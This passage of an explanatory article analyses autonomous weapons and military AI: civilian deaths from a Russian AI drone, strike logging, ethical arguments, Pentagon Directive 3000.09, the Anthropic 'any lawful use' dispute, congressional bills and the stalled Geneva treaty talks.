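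This evidence is much better than what the United Nations panel published about Libya, though it comes largely from one side in the war. The account relies on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, since the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim. But if the drone clipped a building on its way to the tanks, a flying error rather than a mistaken choice of target may have killed the three people. Someone also decided to attack a petrol station. Investigators can ask whether the station was a military objective and what that person expected an explosion there to do.

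The code was readable partly by luck. Russia could encrypt the next version, and a larger warhead might leave nothing to read. A log, an automatic record of the weapon's settings and actions, would help more, but it would still leave some questions about the bus unanswered.

| Question | What a log could prove |
|---|---|
| What did people tell the weapon to attack, and where? | This fully, if the launch unit kept a copy of the settings |
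| Was it acting without an operator? | This too, if it recorded its mode and radio link |
| What did its camera see? | Only what survived the explosion or reached the army before the link failed |
| Why did it classify the bus as a troop carrier? | How confident the software was, but not necessarily why; engineers could rerun it on the same images |
| Who was on the bus? | Very little; this takes witnesses, bodies and documents |
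| Did the commander know about the fault? | That a test report arrived, but not that the commander read or understood it |

Heller finds it hard to imagine that someone could use an autonomous weapon to commit a deliberate crime without leaving a trace of the order in its system. That is plausible, but logs would help less in proving recklessness, which depends on what a person realised at the time.

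The Cove, a professional development site for the Australian Army, has published a proposal to record some of this for decision support systems. After each strike that AI recommended, the unit would note the model, its stated confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about its training data. An investigator could then see whether anyone had looked for evidence beyond the software's recommendation.

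The army that fired the weapon normally controls the log and could withhold or edit it. The army could give an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. This would expose later tampering without revealing military secrets in advance, but would not show that the original entries were true or complete.

### Should a machine ever decide to kill a person?

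Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if they never hit the wrong target. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued that the decision to kill is so grave that a human should make it afresh each time, and that a machine without "morality or mortality" cannot give it the weight it deserves, even if the machine is more accurate. Others argue that the software violates its victims' dignity by treating them as data points. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, takes Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI literally and warns that automated force will most harm the people least able to build or resist it.

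Heller answers that machines only carry out rules that people wrote, so a person has already decided to kill whoever fits the description. Militaries have long used weapons and tactics this way. The Mark 46 torpedo has sought out any submarine within range since the early 1960s. Gunners fire barrages into areas without knowing who is there, and a bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows its victims no better than an autonomous weapon does. Victims of a long-range strike can't tell whether a person or a machine selected them, and some might prefer an accurate machine to a frightened or hateful soldier.

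His point about decisions works well when the weapon hits its intended target, but less well for the bus, because nobody decided to kill the passengers. If the machine did not decide either, they died without anyone making a judgement about them.

Heller's comparison is strongest when an autonomous weapon replaces an artillery barrage. Around 2024, a swarm of ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz. The drones' Ukrainian manufacturer said of the chosen area, "we know everything will be dead", a chilling statement that a gunner shelling the same field could also make.

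The torpedo is a weaker precedent because it targets submarines rather than people. The closest older weapon that attacks people by itself is the anti-personnel mine, which most states have banned. The ICRC (2026) cites that ban as a model, although states adopted it because mines harmed civilians, not because being killed by a device is undignified.

The moral argument is strongest against autonomous weapons that target people where a person could have checked the target first. Unlike a tank, a soldier may be wounded or surrender seconds before the strike, and a person making the decision at that point has a chance to notice. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a specific ban on these anti-personnel weapons.

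If software could reliably recognise surrender, the only remaining objection would be the principle that being killed by a machine is wrong in itself. Heller says that no evidence can refute this principle, since people either accept it or they don't. But if autonomous weapons wrongly killed 80 civilians where soldiers would have killed 100, refusing to use them would mean 20 more civilian deaths. Even Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes the weapons, accepts that fewer civilian deaths would be a strong argument for them.

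Heller expects that improvement eventually but does not claim it has happened. The objection he finds most persuasive is that the weapons could make wars easier to start, though he adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

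## Which rules require human judgement over the use of force?

No treaty requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, and neither does American policy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this by deciding when and where to launch the weapon. The White House ordered a revision of the directive by early September 2026, but no new text appears to be public. In November the members of a United Nations arms treaty agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, but they did not decide whether the rules will be binding.

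### What the directive demands

Even people who work on these weapons have misunderstood the directive. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, an officer in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official when the department revised the policy in January 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

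The phrase about human judgement dates from 2012, and the 2023 revision left it unchanged (CNAS, 2023). In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American officials explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the mission and the surroundings. They added that judgement does not have to involve manual control.

That flexibility makes sense for a ship's gun that has ten seconds to stop a missile, because the ship could sink while a sailor considered each shot. But it also means the phrase rules out very little. An officer who approves every target and one who only draws a search area on a map could both claim to exercise an appropriate level of judgement, and the directive provides no way to tell whether either is wrong.

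The testing requirements are more concrete. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a weapon to work in realistic trials against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. If the weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or request instructions from an operator. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work. Before troops receive the weapon, trials must show that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly.

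None of these requirements sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of false alarms. The directive requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Officials therefore decide for each weapon how many mistakes are acceptable.

#### Senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops use them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. They check that the weapon's design, training and controls allow for human judgement, that its use takes account of people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

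A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes normally needs this approval too. So does a remotely piloted drone that a software update turns into an autonomous weapon. The review can therefore catch a change that would not show up in a budget or purchase order.

Problems introduced by later updates are harder to catch. An approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings become substantially different. Suppose an army updates a drone's software every week, and each update makes false alarms 2 per cent more frequent than the week before. No single update looks like a substantial change, but after 50 weeks false alarms are about 2.7 times as common. The directive separately requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, which should reveal the trend if someone compares the latest version with the approved one.

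Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review if they have no mode intended for autonomous attack. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by firing at objects rather than people. Experiments are also exempt, because the definition of "fielding" excludes tests and exercises, and formal development begins only after the early design work. DAWG, the Pentagon's drone office, could therefore test a new autonomous drone without the three officials' approval, but could not send it into combat without that approval. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

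#### Who can check

Outsiders can check very little of this. As of 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review, according to Lawfare. After the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons the process covered (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Their silence could mean the Pentagon had few such weapons, the exemptions covered most of them, or the reviews were secret.

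A law passed in 2024 requires annual reports to Congress's defence committees on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys. The U.S. Congress provision *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to give notice of waivers. Lawmakers can learn from these reports and notices which weapons the Pentagon approved and which it excused from review, but the committees have no test range to check whether a weapon works as described.

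Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the directive as a sign that the Pentagon was serious about its procedures, but judged it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems. Both points are fair, because the directive sets demanding requirements for engineers but only weakly limits what a commander may delegate. The Pentagon can also rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

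On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). AI companies usually attach conditions to the use of their products, but under Hegseth's order only the law would limit how the military uses them. American law does not require a person to approve each attack, so running a fully autonomous weapon could be a lawful use.

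Anthropic had barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and it rejected contract changes that would have removed both limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. The Pentagon responded that it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance, which it called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement. But it said a company could not dictate the terms of military operations.

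In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic. It labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit, and Anthropic went to court.

Both sides said they did not want today's AI models to run weapons without human involvement, so they disagreed mainly about who should set the limit. The Pentagon could argue that voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and that commanders need to know the software will stay available during a war. But Anthropic's engineers knew how their model failed. A promise based on existing Pentagon policy was also only as strong as that policy, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to rewrite a few months later.

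OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. It said the contract barred using its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive does not require a person to control each attack, so the clause may prohibit much less than it seems to.

Contract terms are also hard to enforce. A company may see little of what users do with its model on a classified network, and the public sees even less. The company's main protection is to refuse to supply the model, but a competitor may then supply one.

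### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The update had to account for rapid advances in AI and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command".

The phrase "human judgement" does not appear in the memorandum's public text, which neither keeps nor drops the requirement for it. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct a system. It makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties and calls for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days. The public text defines "AI incident response" but imposes no duty to report incidents, though a planned classified annex may do so.

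Other clauses reflect the quarrel with Anthropic. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable AI that American forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. These clauses strengthen the government's control over its suppliers but do not determine how much judgement a commander may leave to a weapon.

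Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent a rushed revision from weakening its safeguards, and whether DAWG had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He also raised the less familiar danger that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's troops or civilians, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. This danger gives even an army that cares little about ethics a military reason to test its weapons thoroughly.

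The deadline passed without a public revision, and none appears to have come out by early December, so the public still has to rely on the 2023 version. The Pentagon may have missed the date or issued a revision without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some lawmakers should know if there is a revision.

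### What Congress proposed

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would put the requirement for human judgement into law, so that the Pentagon could not change it alone. The text drew mainly on a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also used parts of a bill from Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Kelly's bill aimed to guarantee "ultimate human responsibility".

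By Liang's account, the Senate committee's bill repeats the directive's phrase and then describes what a system needs in practice:

- human operators can supervise it, and have a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms let people take manual control
- operators receive enough data to monitor it
- it keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The bill would also write the existing review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which faces a deep budget cut, would have to make sure the weapons work in realistic conditions.

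A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses could be especially useful. A shared record might have warned Patriot crews in 2003 about the classification errors that testers had already seen. But the repository would depend on units reporting their own mistakes, which they are less likely to do if commanders punish them for it.

The committee's bill would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, likewise stated that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The bill does not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, though Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban in a separate bill. A president could therefore personally decide to launch but rely on software to choose the targets.

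The bill is much more permissive about planning software. It requires human judgement for military AI as well as autonomous weapons, but the committee largely supported wider use of AI agents. A separate section would have the Pentagon study whether reliance on AI erodes soldiers' skills. That matters because a reviewer who can no longer assess an image without software is not much of a check on that software.

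The House committee's shorter bill told the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, but left most of the details to the department. This would let the rules adapt faster as the technology changes, but the Pentagon would still write the rules for its own weapons.

Neither version was law by 8 December, when the two chambers released texts of the final act that still differed. The requirements for records and incident reports had no equally detailed counterpart in the House committee's bill, so they were more likely to be weakened or dropped in the negotiations than the general commitment to human judgement, which imposes no new obligation on the Pentagon.

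Even the Senate's wording, "ultimate human responsibility", is a weaker requirement than human judgement. A commander can accept responsibility for an attack without having known anything about the target, just as a ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happens while he is asleep. The committee also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

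### British and NATO wording

Britain's policy sets a slightly firmer limit. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence described weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" as unacceptable. But under the policy, people can sometimes exercise control by setting a weapon's limits before an attack, particularly when supervising it in real time would be impractical.

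The British limit differs little in practice from the American directive. If a British and an American officer each sent a weapon to search an empty stretch of sea for two hours, the first could call the preparation context-appropriate involvement and the second could call it appropriate judgement. The British government has also declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, so it is hard to say exactly which weapons its limit covers.

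NATO's 2021 strategy on AI commits its members to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to clear human responsibility for the technology. These principles cover all military AI, including software that only recommends targets, but they carry no penalties. NATO owns few weapons itself, so each member decides how to apply the principles to its own forces. In a joint operation, one country's officers might therefore act on a target list prepared in a way that another country's lawyers would not accept.

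All three texts qualify human involvement with "appropriate". A clearer rule would specify when the last human decision must happen, what the person making it must know, and whether anyone must be able to cancel the attack. Governments have avoided such a rule, partly because the same requirements would not suit both a ship's gun and a drone searching for trucks, and partly because it would restrict them.

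### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. Its members set a useful precedent in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before any army had used them widely. According to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. Members did adopt a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

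#### Ban some, regulate the rest

Many governments favour a treaty banning autonomous weapons that armies cannot use lawfully, for example because nobody can predict what they will hit. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but with limits on their targets and on how long and how widely they may search, and with rules for how people supervise them.

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed strict rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where civilians are not present. Operators would have to supervise these weapons and be able to step in.

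These limits are useful mainly because a planner can apply them before launch. "Search no more than 20 square kilometres for 30 minutes" is easier to follow than "exercise appropriate judgement". But any fixed number will be too generous in a city and too strict in the middle of an ocean, so the proposals usually leave the numbers to commanders, which brings back some of the vagueness.

#### What the members agreed

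The members met in November 2026 to decide what should follow the latest round of expert talks. More than 100 countries wanted new law, according to the Guardian, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed for a binding treaty to be completed within a year. The members negotiated all night but could not overcome Russia's objections. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, they agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding.

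Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the experts have until 2028 to finish. Observers disagreed about how to describe the result. Bot Mutiny's headline describes a collapse. Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate for a binding ban. The Science Diplomat chose a more hopeful title, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

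The change in the experts' task is a reason for cautious optimism. Their mandate from 2023 was to formulate "elements" of an instrument, and now they are supposed to write the instrument itself. But any member can still block the text in 2028, and the countries that opposed a binding treaty this time can do so again.

#### The main positions

The United States and Russia were the main opponents of a treaty mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Science Diplomat reported that the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. American diplomats have long argued that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons, that good practice is more useful than new prohibitions, and that autonomy could make attacks more precise.

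Russia also argues that existing law is sufficient. In 2024 it was one of three countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while 166 voted for it. Russia is using weapons in Ukraine that appear to choose their own targets, so a strict treaty would limit how it fights there.

China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Under the criteria in its 2022 paper for the talks, an unacceptable weapon is lethal, needs no human at any stage, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately and can learn to do more than people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and still build nearly any autonomous drone it found useful.

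Campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, want a binding treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control" and bans autonomous weapons that target people. Many of them would rather negotiate it outside the convention, so that no single country can veto it. Governments agreed treaties this way on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either one.

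The United States and Russia are right that existing law already applies, but that law does not specify how long a weapon may search for targets on its own, and it deals poorly with small risks that add up over hundreds of launches. A treaty could fill both gaps.

The arguments for and against a treaty without the major military powers are more evenly balanced. The mine treaty led many countries to destroy their stockpiles, and it made mines less acceptable even to some countries that never joined. But mines were a cheap, old weapon that many armies could give up. Autonomous drones are new, and an army that is short of soldiers or faces heavy jamming may think it needs them. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would protect few people from the weapons those countries use, at least at first.

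Any treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, whichever countries join. Inspectors can count missiles or look for banned chemicals, but a drone's autonomy depends on software that its owner can install or delete in minutes. Countries would mostly have to rely on each other's public policies and records, and could examine wreckage to check them.

### Three test cases

The table applies four sets of rules to a supervised air defence system, a long-range drone that loses contact while looking for trucks, and software that only recommends targets.

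| Rules | Supervised air defence | Drone out of contact | Recommendation software | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Allowed, usually without senior review | Allowed after senior review or a waiver | Generally not covered | Pentagon officials, and Congress in part |
| Senate committee's bill | Allowed, with records | Unclear, because operators must be able to supervise and intervene | Covered in general terms | Pentagon testers and anyone given access to the records |
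| British policy | Allowed | Depends on the limits set before launch | Covered by general principles for AI | Mainly the Ministry of Defence |
| ICRC proposal | Allowed against military objects, with limits | Not allowed if operators cannot supervise it | Outside the proposal unless part of a weapon | Other governments, mainly through records and wreckage |

#### Air defence

All four sets of rules accept supervised air defence, because an incoming missile leaves little time to decide and usually has nobody on board. That reasoning fails if the system mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile, as Patriot did twice in 2003. Exempting a weapon because of its intended target cannot prevent such a mistake, so the most important human decisions may be when to use automatic mode and which parts of the sky to exclude.

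Current American policy favours speed. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The order covers many kinds of defences, including ones that people aim themselves. Its purpose is sensible, because slow approvals can leave a base undefended. But officials will be tempted to approve requests too readily, as targeting reviewers are when they must justify only their refusals. A record of near misses would show the risk of approving too readily, and an independent tester could compare that record with the system's radar data.

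#### A weapon out of contact

The rules differ most in how they apply to the drone. The directive does not require a radio link. If the drone cannot keep within its commander's limits, it must stop or ask an operator, and without a link it can only stop. A weapon that reliably stops after 30 minutes, or at the edge of its area, could meet that requirement.

The Senate committee's bill may be stricter, depending on how it is read. Taken literally, its requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control would rule out a drone that its operators cannot contact. A looser reading would require designers to provide these functions but accept that the link may fail in combat, with an automatic abort counting as the fail-safe. The committee's enthusiasm for autonomous weapons suggests the looser reading, which the Pentagon would prefer. If Congress means the strict one, it should say so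 in the text, because the two readings differ on whether an army may keep using these weapons under heavy jamming.

The ICRC's demand for supervision would rule this drone out. That would prevent some terrible mistakes, but an army under attack might accept the risk over open country rather than let enemy supplies through. A rule that allowed such weapons only in areas without civilians would keep more of the military benefit, but it would depend on the army knowing that no civilians were there and being honest about what it knew.

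Investigators could check whether a drone stayed within such a limit by comparing the area and time in its recorded settings with the place and time of the explosion. A strike outside the area would show that the drone malfunctioned or that the record was false. However, the comparison could not show whether a person had judged the limits carefully.

#### Software that only recommends

The strictest rules tend to leave out software that only recommends targets, although it influences far more attacks today than autonomous weapons do. The directive's testing and review would apply to this software only under a broader definition of a weapon, such as the one CSIS proposes. Even then, review by three senior officials would be slow and mostly irrelevant, since the danger depends on how carefully people use the software's recommendations.

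A more suitable rule would require records like those proposed on the Australian Army's site, but would cover rejected targets as well as strikes. The Senate committee's requirement to keep target-selection records could provide some of these records if Congress applies it to advisory software.

Approval records alone would not show that people were exercising judgement. If reviewers accept 990 of 1,000 recommendations, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may be careless. An auditor could find out by planting 50 clearly wrong targets among the recommendations, with safeguards to prevent attacks on them. The reviewers are examining the evidence if they reject 45 of the 50, but mostly approving targets without checking if they reject only five.

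No American, British or NATO rule discussed here requires this audit. An army could run it without revealing its intelligence to the public, and a parliamentary committee or inspector general could see the results in secret.
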